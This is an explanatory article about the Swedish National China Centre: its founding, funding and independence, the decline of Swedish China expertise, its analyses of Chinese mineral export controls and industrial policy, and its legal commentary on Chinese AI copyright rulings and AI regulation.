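# The Swedish National China Centre and its analysis of Chinese technology and AI

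## The Centre's origin, mandate and ways of working

The Swedish National China Centre (Nationellt kunskapscentrum om Kina, NKK) is a research and advisory body in Stockholm that informs Swedish decision makers about China. It is part of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (Utrikespolitiska institutet, UI), an independent institute for research and public education on foreign policy. UI and the Government Offices (the Swedish ministries) agreed to set up the Centre in 2021, and the state pays for most of its activities. The Centre's staff write about diplomacy, trade, climate and espionage. Much of their work concerns technology, including Chinese industrial policy, AI and its regulation, and the risks that Chinese equipment, investment and research ties bring to Sweden and Europe.

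### Why the government wanted a China centre

Relations between Sweden and China were bad when the idea for the Centre arose. Gui Congyou was China's ambassador from 2017 to 2021, and the Swedish Foreign Ministry summoned him 40 times in five years, according to the Stockholm think tank ISDP (2025). By autumn 2019, Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen and former Hong Kong bookseller, had spent much of the previous four years in detention for publishing politically sensitive material. The South China Morning Post described Sweden's relations with China at that point as the worst of any EU member's. Echowall's *Solving Sweden's China Puzzle* recounts that the Swedish government decided in early 2019 to write a China strategy, and that in March the European Commission called China an economic competitor for the first time.

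The Government of Sweden's *Approach to matters relating to China*, a communication to parliament dated 26 September 2019, set out five principles for dealing with China, the last being to increase knowledge of conditions there. Ministers saw a need to invest in this knowledge "throughout our society" and began preparing a national, research-based knowledge centre. Technology was a large part of their reasoning. They wrote that huge amounts of data, combined with supercomputers and AI algorithms, could in the long term give China a strategic advantage, and that China might come to shape the standards for future technology. Swedish companies needed access to Chinese innovation but faced industrial espionage and a Chinese policy of putting civilian research to military use, and weighing the benefits against the risks required people who knew China.

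Academics made a similar complaint. In a background paper for a government-commissioned study, Marina Svensson, director of a research centre at Lund University, argued that Sweden lagged behind other European countries in China research and had to train a new generation of experts.

Members of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, welcomed the Centre but had reservations. In *med anledning av skr. 2019/20:18 Arbetet i frågor som rör Kina*, Lundgren of the Centre Party (which is unconnected with the Centre) complained that the government had not defined the new body's purpose, and asked whether a municipality or company could contact it for advice. Lundgren wanted it to grow out of an existing research environment, such as the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). The Christian Democrats, in a motion to the Riksdag, thought its main job should be to gather existing knowledge and put it to practical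 use.

In June 2020 the government chose UI as the host, which raised a new worry. In a written question titled *Nationellt kunskapscentrum för frågor rörande Kina*, Hans Wallmark (2020) of the Moderate Party asked whether the new body would be anything more than an annex to UI. Foreign minister Ann Linde (2020) replied, in an answer with the same title, that it would concentrate on China as an actor in Sweden, in Sweden's neighbourhood and in the EU, and would be a hub in a wide network of China expertise. On the annex question, she pointed to the job advertisement for the director, which promised "a separate and independent function" at UI.

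### Place, money and people

The Centre resulted from a 2021 agreement. In *Swedish National China Centre*, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs describes it as a separate and independent part of the institute with four tasks: producing policy-relevant research, analysing current events, synthesising and scrutinising other people's research, and advising decision makers. Its main audiences are the Government Offices and the government agencies. Its secondary audiences are parliament, municipalities, regions, academia, industry, trade unions and civil society.

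The Centre is only partly separate from UI, a non-profit association. Utrikespolitiska institutet's *Årsredovisning* for 2023, its annual accounts, includes the Centre's finances and staff, and the Centre's director sits in UI's management group. The accounts also combine the Foreign Ministry's grants to the Centre with those to its sister centre, the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS). These grants totalled SEK 17.0 million in 2022 and SEK 26.5 million in 2023. At the end of 2023 the Centre had 16 staff and SCEEUS had 11. Splitting that year's grants by headcount would give the Centre roughly SEK 16 million, but this is a guess because the accounts give no separate figure. UI's workforce nearly doubled during a three-year build-up phase that ended in 2023.

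Linde opened both centres in April 2022, at the event UI describes in *Inauguration of the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies*. Each later launched its own website and visual identity, as SCEEUS announced.

The director, Björn Jerdén, is a political scientist who headed UI's Asia Programme from 2016 to 2020, according to the institute's profile *Björn Jerdén*. Miriam Tardell, head of section, studies Chinese science and technology policy and the difficulties Swedish universities face in working with Chinese partners. She was previously at Uppsala University, the Foreign Ministry and the embassies in Beijing and Tokyo, according to the institute's profile *Miriam Tardell*. Much of the work such staff do for the state does not appear in the Centre's own publications. For example, Jerdén provided China expertise, helped with methodology and contributed a commentary for *Sverigebilder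 i Kina* (2021), a study by Svenska institutet, the state agency that promotes Sweden abroad.

### Publications, evidence and terms

The Centre publishes its longer studies as reports. Its briefs are shorter and address one practical question, such as when a Swedish public buyer may reject a Chinese supplier. Its commentaries discuss current developments. For example, *Mot ökad internationalisering av kinesisk forskning* (2025) starts from Xi Jinping's call for open international research and compares it with China's tightening limits on foreign access to data.

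The Centre's annual review for 2025, *2025 Sverige och Kina i återblick* (von Sydow, Amir and colleagues, 2026), combines a month-by-month chronicle with twelve short chapters on subjects from Volvo Cars to suspected spying on Uyghurs in Sweden. The handbook *Kina i korthet* (Mo Welin, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) explains the Communist Party, the Chinese economy, security threats and research to officials, politicians and business people who deal with China at work. The rest of the Centre's output consists of newsletters and a yearly conference, Kinaforum.

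The Centre states in its reports that UI handles quality control internally and that any opinions are the author's. The editors of the annual review and the handbook also thank unnamed outside contacts for checking the text. This process is less rigorous than anonymous review by independent specialists, and the publications are best treated as expert analysis whose sources readers can check.

The Centre's analysts use Chinese policy texts (plans, laws and speeches) to establish the leadership's goals and how it ranks them. A commentary on copyright uses court rulings to show how Chinese judges apply existing law to AI. Swedish cases, such as a blocked investment or a spying trial, show how risks arise in practice. Surveys, including one of Swedish researchers with Chinese partners, record experience and opinion. The analysts also use publication data to count the articles that Swedish and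 Chinese scientists write together.

Five terms recur in the Centre's work on technology. De-risking means reducing dangerous dependence on a country without ending trade with it. The Swedish network equipment maker Waystream did something close to this in April 2025, when it decided to move its Chinese production home, citing geopolitics and carbon emissions. An export control requires a state licence to sell certain goods, materials or technologies abroad. China can use such controls to great effect in minerals, where it has a near-monopoly. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies under rules of open competition. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own computers, so its maker cannot later switch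 off the copies.

### The shrinking supply of China experts

According to the Centre, Sweden has mostly not acquired the knowledge called for in the 2019 communication. For *Tillbakagången för svenskt Kinakunnande och hur vi kan vända utvecklingen* ("The decline of Swedish China expertise and how we can reverse it"), Mackerle and Jerdén (2026) searched education, study-grant and research databases for the years since 2012 and wrote to adult education associations and Swedish missions in China.

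| Indicator | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary leavers with a grade in Chinese | 877 (2014/15) | 264 (2024/25) |
| University beginners in Chinese, full-time equivalents | 1,138 (2012) | 960 (2025) |
| Beginners at adult education associations | 235 (2013) | 144 (2025) |
| Students in China who arranged their own place, outside exchange schemes | 133 (2013/14) | 21 (2024/25) |
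| Swedes living long-term in China | about 3,000 (before the pandemic) | 2,000–2,500 (2025) |
| Undergraduates in China area studies, full-time equivalents | 170 (2019) | 318 (2025) |

The school figure fell by 74 percent, adjusted for growth in pupil numbers, after a 2012 government plan to bring Chinese into Swedish schools. In 2024/25, 12 language students in China received Swedish state support, less than a twentieth of the peak. Research has declined less. Swedish universities accepted 83 doctoral theses on China in the social sciences and humanities between 2012 and 2025, with a little over two thirds as many in the last five years as in the first five. Grants for China projects averaged SEK 14.4 million a year, with no clear trend. Mackerle and Jerdén estimate that this is a few thousandths of all funding in those fields.

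The number of university beginners had fallen to 783 in 2024, 31 percent below the peak, and then rebounded to 960. Distance courses at Dalarna University drove much of the recovery, and about a fifth of their students live abroad. Most of the decline had happened by 2017, before the sharpest rise in Swedes' hostility to China, so that hostility does not easily explain it. Mackerle and Jerdén do not claim to have found the causes.

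Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. According to the summary, the number of beginners at the adult education associations has fallen to less than half the 2013 level, but the drop from 235 to 144 leaves it at 61 percent. The report puts growth in area studies since 2019 at over 140 percent, but the undergraduate figures show 87 percent, and there are too few postgraduates to account for the difference. Beginner numbers did fall and area studies did grow, but the yearly counts are safer to quote than these percentages. Both discrepancies passed UI's internal quality control.

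Mackerle and Jerdén also grant that today's experts are a strong group. Sweden ranks near the top in Europe for the number of China specialists at policy-oriented research organisations. But many of them trained in the 2000s or earlier, and too few younger people are following. This directly affects technology policy, since without such specialists Swedish authorities will find it harder to spot risky dependencies or judge which research partnerships are worth having.

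*Dialogue among Swedish research organisations on China*, UI's summary of a meeting it hosted on 17 September 2025, shows that present strength. FOI has eight researchers in its Asia Programme, seven of whom work on China, and studies Chinese military power, innovation and technology transfer with funding from the Ministry of Defence. The National Board of Trade, a government agency, covers trade policy and passes some of its work to the Foreign Ministry unpublished. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, follows the competition between the United States and China in AI and semiconductors. The privately run Research Institute of Industrial Economics studies Chinese takeovers of Swedish firms. ISDP houses the similarly named Stockholm China Centre, whose work includes building exchange with Chinese institutes. The Centre has a mandate to serve the whole of Swedish society on any China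 question, whereas most of the others have a speciality or a single funder with particular needs.

### Independence from the state

The Foreign Ministry is the Centre's main funder and its most important reader. It provided SEK 53.0 million of the SEK 66.0 million that Utrikespolitiska institutet (UI) received in 2023, or 80 percent. One of the two auditors who sign UI's accounts is a lay auditor from the ministry. UI has not had its own line in the state budget since the 2025 budget. The Centre Party wanted to restore it, according to the budget report of the Riksdag's foreign affairs committee, but the committee backed the government's proposal. Parliament has some oversight of the arrangement through the same committee, which decided in October 2023 to review the creation of the two centres and appended the material to its budget report.

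However, the Centre is a separate part of UI, UI as an organisation takes no position on policy questions, and all opinions are attributed to their authors. These arrangements guard against an official line imposed from above, but they do not protect the Centre's budget. A researcher who wanted to keep a ministry's goodwill could still soften a conclusion without being ordered to.

The published record offers some evidence that staff speak up. Mackerle and Jerdén call the stagnation in China expertise a failure and write that measures to encourage people to learn about China have been insufficient. They blame this partly on the fact that no one is responsible for the problem, and they ask the government to declare China expertise a national interest. They also want Chinese taught at the armed forces' interpreter school and oppose the threatened closure of Stockholm's Museum of Far Eastern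 Antiquities. This is open criticism of Swedish policy from the Centre's own director, but it is fairly safe criticism. The failure spans governments of different parties since 2012, universities and research funders share the blame, and the remedies include more money for China research, which could benefit the Centre. A publication that contradicted a China policy the sitting government was defending would be much stronger evidence of independence.

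## Readings of Chinese policy on technology, standards and rivalry with the United States

Since 2023 China has required export licences for a growing list of minerals that foreign manufacturers need. Irekvist Rehn (2026) argues in *Technology as leverage* that these controls grew out of a strategy much older than the present quarrel with the United States. The commentary is part of the Centre's series on the new Five-Year Plan, China's main economic planning document, which covers 2026 to 2030.

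### Technology and the survival of the regime

The argument starts with the Opium Wars and China's defeat by Japan in 1895, which exposed the country's technological weakness. Qing reformers came to see selective dealings with foreign powers as a way to build the strength the regime needed to survive. The Communist Party also linked technology to survival. After 1978 it opened the economy to catch up, and the technologies selected in its 1978–1985 science plan reappear in later programmes up to the 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. The 2006 Five-Year Plan shifted the emphasis from absorbing foreign technology to owning it.

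Irekvist Rehn concludes from this history that China's leaders see technological rivalry as zero-sum and welcome foreign trade and research ties only as long as these add to China's relative power.

This reading draws mostly on Chinese speeches, plans and white papers. In 2018 Xi Jinping argued that China could not obtain key technologies by asking for, buying or begging for them. In 2020 he called on China to strengthen its ability to deter foreign cut-offs of technology and to make other countries more dependent on Chinese supply chains. A 2021 white paper on export controls links control over advanced technology to national power, and a 2025 white paper on national security mentions export controls five times. At a meeting in October 2025, which the commentary misdates to 2024, the party's Central Committee called on China to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. The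 new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs and for a stronger export control system.

China's leverage today comes from materials at the start of the supply chain. Wachtmeister (2025) writes in *China's mineral export restrictions*, a report from the Centre, that China refines 95 percent of the world's gallium and 91 percent of its rare earths. Irekvist Rehn thinks overuse would waste this advantage, because broad restrictions would hurt China's own export-dependent economy and give foreign buyers more reason to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, for example, Japan spent a decade diversifying its supply and greatly reduced its dependence, as Bohman, Wong and Ferguson (2025) recount in *China's sanctions gambit*.

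Irekvist Rehn sees the greater danger for Europe in the longer term. If China comes to lead in fields such as quantum technology, synthetic biology and AI, it could restrict access to advanced technologies as well as raw materials. This would not stop factories overnight, but China could influence which technologies other countries develop and which technical standards they adopt. This is the most speculative step in the argument. The texts show that China wants to lead, but Irekvist Rehn infers how it would use that lead from the mineral controls. China set a small precedent in December 2023, when it banned exports of the technology for making rare earth magnets.

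### The rare earth rules of 2025

Rare earths are a group of metals, several of which go into the permanent magnets in electric car motors, wind turbines and weapons. On 4 April 2025, after a US tariff announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for seven of them and for related products, including magnets. The timeline in *China's sanctions gambit* gives the date as 14 March, before the US announcement. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. It did not ban exports or name a target country, so officials could slow or speed up shipments case by case.

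By early June, Chinese authorities had approved only a small fraction of the export applications, and some European carmakers and producers of medical equipment reportedly had to halt production. Bohman and colleagues cite two explanations from observers, a bureaucratic backlog and a deliberate warning to the EU, but do not strongly favour either. Magnet exports fell by 73 percent in May but had recovered by July and August. The disruption to raw materials was worse. Exports of yttrium oxide averaged half their earlier level, and the European price of dysprosium oxide rose by as much as 289 percent.

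On 9 October the ministry announced a much wider set of rules, covering five more rare earths, processing equipment, lithium-ion batteries and graphite materials for battery anodes. The rules also required licences for goods made outside China that contained even small amounts of the restricted Chinese materials. Three weeks later Xi and Donald Trump agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, and China postponed the October rules. It suspended the battery and anode rules until 10 November 2026. The postponement did not cover the April licences. In *Sverige och Kina i återblick*, the annual review von Sydow edited, Amir, Andersson and colleagues (2026) found it still unclear what the postponement meant in practice for Swedish and European companies.

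### Strategy or retaliation

Irekvist Rehn denies that the controls are a short-term reaction to US measures. According to Amir and colleagues, however, many observers see them as a direct response to American tariffs and chip export controls. Wachtmeister also reads them as mainly a response to Washington, and their timing is the best evidence for this view.

| US measure | Chinese mineral measure | Interval |
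|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, 7 October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 9 months |
| Tighter chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 days |
| Further chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 day |
| 10 percent tariff, 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | Same day |
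| "Liberation Day" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 days |

Some evidence does not fit the reading of China's export controls as retaliation for American measures. Wachtmeister's timeline shows no new American step just before China announced export licensing for antimony in August 2024, and many observers regarded the October 2025 rules as China's own escalation ahead of the Busan meeting. The destinations of Chinese exports are mixed evidence. Gallium exports to the United States and the Netherlands stopped as soon as the licensing rules took effect, a few months after the Dutch had joined the American restrictions on chipmaking machines. But Japan, which had also joined the restrictions, continued to receive wrought gallium and graphite, while India's imports of Chinese natural graphite stopped completely even though it had not joined.

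Wachtmeister also finds motives for the controls that would exist without a trade war. European gallium prices rose by as much as 365 percent while Chinese prices rose far less, which gives manufacturers in China an advantage. The controls may hold back Western rearmament, and they make it harder for other countries to build their own mineral industries.

An unpublished Chinese list offers some support for the long-term reading. In *What does China's undisclosed strategic minerals catalogue reveal about its industrial priorities?*, Andersson (2026) examines a list of 36 "strategic minerals" that China reportedly included in its mineral plan for 2021–2025. The government released neither the plan nor the list, but academic articles, blogs and financial media in China have reproduced the list, and Andersson judges it genuine. The list adds 12 minerals to the 24 in the 2016 catalogue, including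 gallium and germanium. If it dates from 2021, Chinese planners had marked both metals as strategic before the American chip controls of October 2022. That does not prove they already meant to restrict exports, and Washington had already cut Huawei's access to American chips in 2019.

Both readings can be true of the same policy. China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, well before most of the measures in the table, so Beijing already had the legal means to act. It seems to have timed its use of the law in response to American actions. In a 2020 speech that is among Irekvist Rehn's sources, Xi called for a way to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies, which amounts to planning for retaliation. Andersson takes a position in between, arguing that domestic aims such as industrial upgrading have long driven Chinese mineral policy, but that in recent years China has become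 more willing to use its dominance against others.

The readings differ more about the future. If retaliation is the main motive, a lasting truce should make exports easier, as Wachtmeister expects. A permanent strategy would give Beijing reason to keep the licences even in calm periods. Wachtmeister's trade data end in October 2025, the month of the truce, which is too early to test either prediction.

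### From informal to formal pressure

China used to prefer economic pressure it could deny, such as customs delays, sudden food safety objections and consumer boycotts. Bohman and colleagues compiled a database of more than 200 Chinese sanctions imposed between 2010 and 2025. They count a sanction as formal if the government openly ties it to political or security goals and enforces it through laws made for that purpose. By this definition, formal sanctions have outnumbered informal ones since 2023. The trend is plausible, though the database probably misses some informal sanctions because the state hides its part in them.

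Formal controls allow China to escalate in two steps. It first requires export licences, which force exporters to tell the government who buys what and in what quantities. It can then restrict or ban the exports, and it banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States 17 months after announcing licences for them. Bohman and colleagues suggest that an open legal threat was also easier for American officials and companies to understand and believe. Amir and colleagues add that the new controls work better because China has spent the past decade consolidating its rare earth industry, which once had many small producers and widespread smuggling. Exporters now find the rules harder to evade.

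Informal pressure continues, but it is hard to document. According to the annual review, an unofficial stop on graphite exports to Sweden has been in place since 2020. Wachtmeister checked Chinese and Swedish customs data and found that some graphite still arrives, although much less than before, so "sharp reduction" is a safer description than "stop". Swedish importers reported no supply problems.

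### Industrial policy, overcapacity and Ericsson

China can use minerals and technology as leverage only where it dominates production, and it has spent heavily to reach that position. Amir and colleagues explain that infrastructure and property, which used to drive growth, are now saturated and deep in debt. The leadership has turned to what it calls "new productive forces", meaning advanced manufacturing and AI. Since the start of the century the state has subsidised industries it considers strategic, and China now dominates batteries, wind turbines and solar panels. In 2023 it accounted for 29 percent of world manufacturing. Even without the subsidies, European companies would struggle to compete with China's scale, speed and relatively cheap labour.

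Lenk (2026), in *What does China’s new five-year plan mean for the EU?*, explains how the same policy leads China to produce more than it can sell at home. Beijing sets the priorities, and provinces and cities turn them into investments. Beijing often judges local governments against national targets, so they compete to attract the same favoured industries and build too many factories. Price wars follow, and companies export what they cannot sell in China. Lenk, a legal adviser at the National Board of Trade and a member of the Centre's expert group, expects today's "future industries" to repeat the pattern of solar panels and electric cars.

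von Sydow (2026), in *A new Great Leap Forward?*, collects signs of the cost. More than a quarter of China's listed companies made a loss in the first half of 2025. About 12 percent of Chinese firms do not earn enough to cover their interest payments, and in green technology the share is almost 30 percent. Von Sydow argues that the leadership accepts these losses because it believes technological supremacy will shift world power towards China.

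That is a plausible reading of the party's stated goals for 2035 and 2049, but the brief also lists more ordinary reasons for continuing the current policy. Ending support would bankrupt many companies, raise unemployment and endanger the growth target. Xi may also fear that richer consumers would weaken the party's control. These motives could produce much the same plan even if nobody in Beijing wanted to overtake the West, and the plan's wording does not show which motives shaped it.

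The disagreement affects their advice to Europe. Von Sydow wants the EU to reduce its overall exposure to the Chinese market and doubts that anyone can identify in advance which dependencies are safe. Irekvist Rehn asks governments to decide sector by sector how much dependence they will accept. Lenk argues that tariffs may slow a surge of imports but cannot change the growth model behind it, so Europe also has to invest in innovation and find other suppliers.

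Ericsson's position in China shows how the pursuit of self-reliance can affect a Swedish company. Buyers there must put Ericsson's equipment through security reviews that last months, while Chinese competitors avoid them. According to Amir and colleagues, the combined share of Ericsson and its Finnish rival Nokia in Chinese mobile networks fell from 12 percent in 2020 to 4 percent in 2025. In September 2025 a Nokia manager said that Chinese authorities had told both companies orally that they would eventually be shut out altogether on national security grounds. Their review gives no source for the market shares, and the combined figure does not show how much Ericsson itself lost, or how much of the decline came from the drive for self-reliance rather than from possible retaliation for Sweden's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020.

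### Older chips and technical standards

In *China's legacy chip buildout*, a UI brief that is not one of the Centre's publications, Rühlig (2025) argues that overcapacity does not explain China's expansion in older-generation chips, roughly those made with processes of 28 nanometres and above. Cars, medical devices, drones and aircraft mostly use such chips. China has around 30 percent of world manufacturing capacity and accounts for 40 percent of the planned expansion.

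Rühlig argues that real demand will absorb most of this output. One unpublished industry study projected that even if China completed every announced plant by 2030, its production would meet only 90 percent of Chinese demand. Europe faces a shortfall of 12.7 million wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a year by 2030, and its announced plants would supply 4.5 million of these. Europe will have to import the rest, and no other country is building nearly as much capacity as China.

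The structure of the industry also favours China. Nearly two thirds of China's planned capacity is in foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs and can serve many kinds of customer. The EU figure is 13 percent, because most European chipmakers manufacture their own designs.

Europe could therefore become dependent on Chinese chips even without a flood of unwanted exports. Rühlig considers this risk serious for power transistors (which handle high voltages in cars and electronics), probably temporary for flash memory, and unlikely for general-purpose microcontrollers. If this is right, broad tariffs would be the wrong response, since Europe needs the chips. Rühlig instead favours expanding supply in other countries, securing European companies' access to the Chinese market and protecting the European technologies that China still needs.

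The Centre does not appear to have published a study of technical standards under its own name. In its Five-Year Plan series, Irekvist Rehn argues that China is investing in robotics and similar fields partly to shape international standards from the start, but offers no evidence from the bodies that set them.

### What Chinese scholars expect

*China rises in an unstable world* (von Sydow, 2026) looks beyond official documents, which give only the government's line, to forecasts in about 60 Chinese texts published since early 2022, mostly academic articles and think tank reports. Von Sydow found the texts through keyword searches and left out those that followed official statements too closely.

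Most of these scholars treat technological and economic development as the main force behind shifts in world power. They see the United States and China as the two future technological superpowers, with Europe and Russia well behind. Some expect the division into rival American and Chinese technology camps to last 10 to 20 years or longer. Xia Qingjie, an economist at Peking University, forecasts that heavy American pressure will continue until 2040, and that by then China will have overcome its technological bottlenecks and become largely immune to sanctions on its high-tech sector. Xia nevertheless expects the United States to bring manufacturing home in semiconductors, AI and biopharmaceuticals.

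These forecasts fit Irekvist Rehn's picture of a long rivalry over technology, but they are weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. Censorship limits what scholars can publish, and von Sydow decided case by case which texts were propaganda. Few of the forecasts give a date. Von Sydow cites the Five-Year Plan brief discussed above for the conclusion that China's global strategy rests on technological and economic supremacy, so the two publications are not independent support for it.

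### Stated aims and actual implementation

Policy texts are good evidence of what China's leaders want officials to pursue, especially when the same aim recurs over decades and under different leaders. They are much weaker evidence of results. Made in China 2025 set a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and key materials. Rühlig cites estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group that put China's self-sufficiency in chips at 22 percent by 2022–23.

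Texts can also mislead about how officials apply a rule. In August 2024 the Ministry of Commerce maintained that its mineral controls targeted no particular country, but Wachtmeister needed customs data to show that gallium exports to the United States had fallen to zero a year earlier. The new Five-Year Plan promises both to keep global mineral supplies stable and to strengthen export controls, and only licence decisions and shipments will show which aim comes first. Local governments add uncertainty because they choose many of the projects that carry out a national plan.

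Some of the relevant texts are no longer public. The mineral plan for 2016–2020, which set the overall goals for exploration and development, was open to foreign analysts, and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *The growing secrecy around China's mineral resources planning* could draw on it. China withheld the plan for 2021–2025, and in 2025 it stopped announcing its rare earth quotas, which it had published for more than three decades. It has also blocked foreign access to some government websites. Andersson could reconstruct the list of strategic minerals from Chinese sources, but not the method officials used to choose them.

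## Legal analysis of China's AI industry and AI rules

*Li mot Liu* (2024), by the Centre's analyst Hanna Carlsson, closely examines a copyright dispute that the Beijing Internet Court decided on 27 November 2023. According to Carlsson, the court was the first in the world to grant copyright in an image made with AI. She argues that the ruling was meant to promote China's AI industry, but doubts that it will.

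### Li v. Liu

Li had made the image by typing text prompts into an AI program and had posted it with a watermark on a social media platform. Liu later used it without permission, and without the watermark, in a blog post on another platform. Li sued, and because Liu could not explain where the image came from, the court assumed that Liu had removed the watermark. It found infringement but had difficulty estimating the loss, and set damages at 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars.

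The court first had to decide whether the image was a "work". Chinese law requires a work to be original, which generally means that someone created it independently and that it reflects personal expression. The court found that Li's input met both conditions, because the prompts showed independent intellectual effort and the choice of words and parameters (the program's settings) reflected Li's aesthetic taste and was more than mechanical work. It therefore concluded that Li was the author of the image.

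Chinese copyright law does not accept an AI tool as an author. If the court had treated the program as the creator, nobody would have owned the image, so to protect it the court had to treat the user as the author. Carlsson worries that this lowers the bar for originality, because almost anything could be protected if a few typed instructions are enough. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office takes the opposite view, that images produced from text prompts have no copyright because a human must have made free creative choices. Its American counterpart agrees, while South Korean officials have shown some openness to protection. Carlsson does not expect the Chinese approach to spread to the West.

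### The industrial motive

Carlsson argues that the ruling had an industrial motive, because ownership should make AI-generated works more profitable, which should attract investment and bring China closer to its goal of leading the world in AI. Her evidence for this motive comes from the judgment itself and an interview with the judge, and is better than the evidence for most claims about Chinese intentions. She also quotes an intellectual property lawyer, Qiao Wanli, who sees an AI industry worth billions behind the 500 yuan award, and cites the law professor Angela Zhang, who expects the ruling to influence similar cases and strongly encourage the industry.

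Carlsson lists reasons to doubt the ruling's importance. The Beijing Internet Court is a court of first instance, whose rulings carry little weight as precedent, and nobody appealed, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Liu also never disputed that the image was original, and argued instead about matters such as the market value of an AI image. A defendant who did contest originality might win. Carlsson also writes that the judgment lacks any reasoning on whether the image and prompts were creative enough, but this seems to conflict with her own account of the court's findings about Li's taste. A safer conclusion is that the court did give reasons for finding the image original, but Liu had not contested that point.

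Her economic objection is more serious. An exclusive right to an AI image stops other people from using it, and AI can produce far more images than people can. Granting such rights could therefore hinder the industry the policy is supposed to help. The right in this case also went to Li, a user, not the company behind the software, so AI companies benefit only if customers value owning what they make. Carlsson suggests that the terms of use of AI services, or a new and narrower right that does not depend on originality, might settle ownership with less damage to ordinary copyright.

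### Rulings before and after

For contrast, Carlsson describes an earlier case in which the same court refused copyright for material generated by data analysis software, because the creator must be a natural person. The law firm Feilin sued the internet company Baidu in 2018, and the court ruled in April 2019, not in 2018 as Carlsson writes. She also wrongly reports that the court found no infringement. The court denied copyright for the report that the software had produced automatically, but it protected the firm's own article and ordered Baidu to pay a small sum for infringing it.

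She also leaves out a contrary ruling from December 2019, in which a district court in Shenzhen protected a stock market report that Tencent had produced with its writing software Dreamwriter. The court found the necessary human contribution in the Tencent team's choices of data, templates and style. The Shenzhen ruling is consistent with the claim that Li v. Liu was the first to protect an AI image, but it makes Li v. Liu less novel, because a Chinese court had accepted nearly four years earlier that people who set up and steer a program could own its output.

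On 26 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against an AI platform whose image generator produced pictures too similar to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The holder of rights in the character had sued the platform. Carlsson thinks the ruling may have weakened the encouragement that Li v. Liu gave the industry, and cites Zhou Chengxiong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who fears that legal risk will make AI companies hesitate to invest. But the two rulings are compatible, since a user can hold copyright in a new image even if a platform is liable for copying an existing character. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan, which is unlikely to deter a large company by itself.

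Carlsson wrote about a year after Li v. Liu and had seen no new ruling on whether AI images qualify for copyright. She thought this might mean that China had stopped adapting copyright to AI and hoped the judgment would be forgotten. Later events do not support this interpretation. A court in Changshu, near Shanghai, had already granted copyright in an AI-assisted picture of a heart in October 2024, though the ruling did not become widely known until March 2025. The creator had revised the prompts repeatedly and then edited the result in Photoshop.

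Other users have lost their cases. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI images of butterfly-shaped chairs, and in 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself ruled against a user who could not produce records of how an image was made. Chinese judges still look for a human author behind the prompts, as they did in Li v. Liu, but they now ask for proof of that person's work. Carlsson was right that contested cases could end differently, but the question has not gone away, although Carlsson suspected it would.

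### Chinese AI rules

Carlsson relates the ruling to China's wider approach to AI. China has invested heavily in AI and tried to give it favourable rules, but the need for firmer control has grown since about 2020. A single law on producing and owning AI works might slow development, so most rules have come from individual court cases or narrower legislation, such as cybersecurity law. The State Council, China's government, included a general AI law in its 2023 legislative plan. By late 2024 the visible result was a draft by academics that prioritised the industry's growth.

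This description fits the rules on copyright better than those on content. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which cover services open to the Chinese public, took effect in August 2023, before the judgment in Li v. Liu. They require training data and answers to respect "core socialist values", as Colville, Yang and colleagues explain in *Guided Intelligence*, a February 2026 report. A company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before releasing it to the public. The filing includes the company's guidelines for vetting data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The regulator reportedly also tests the models itself. A technical standard from May 2025 sets out 31 criteria for a model's output.

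Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. In December 2025 the authorities proposed rules to protect children from chatbot content that encourages gambling, violence or self-harm, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from the Berlin think tank MERICS. An amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026. China still had no general AI law in March 2026, when the state planning commission called for progress on AI-related legislation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, describes this and similar wording in other documents as a possible sign of more regulation that year. The piecemeal approach that Carlsson described has lasted, but the state controls what models may answer much more strictly than her account of an industry-friendly state suggests.

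### The Centre's other writing on AI

The Centre does not appear to have published a full-length study of Chinese AI, and it mostly treats AI as one technology among many. In their handbook, Mo Welin and colleagues count AI among the research fields in which China leads the world, note its place in the previous Five-Year Plan, and mention that China uses it in Taiwan to make propaganda look homegrown. In a chapter interview, Carlsson points out that many Chinese laws are vaguely written and leave key terms undefined, so compliance varies widely. Foreign companies also still complain about weak protection of intellectual property, and a new right to AI images is worth little to investors who doubt that courts will enforce existing rights.

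Lenk gives the fullest account of AI in the new Five-Year Plan. Chinese planners want to support AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), robots with built-in AI, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. They want AI to do more of the work in research, such as crop breeding. They also plan more data centres, better use of existing computing capacity, and wider use of cloud services by state bodies and companies. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) cautiously, mainly as a direction for exploratory research. Lenk names AI among the industries at risk of overcapacity but does not explain how it would arise. A surplus of models would work differently from a surplus of solar panels, since another copy of a model costs almost nothing to make.

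In the brief on the costs of the plan, von Sydow treats AI as part of the "next round of technological revolution" that China means to lead. The brief also cites official statistics showing that wages are falling in some sectors, including AI. Von Sydow cites a finding that China leads research in almost 90 percent of critical technologies, but this finding is based on highly cited papers and does not measure who has the best models or earns the most from them.

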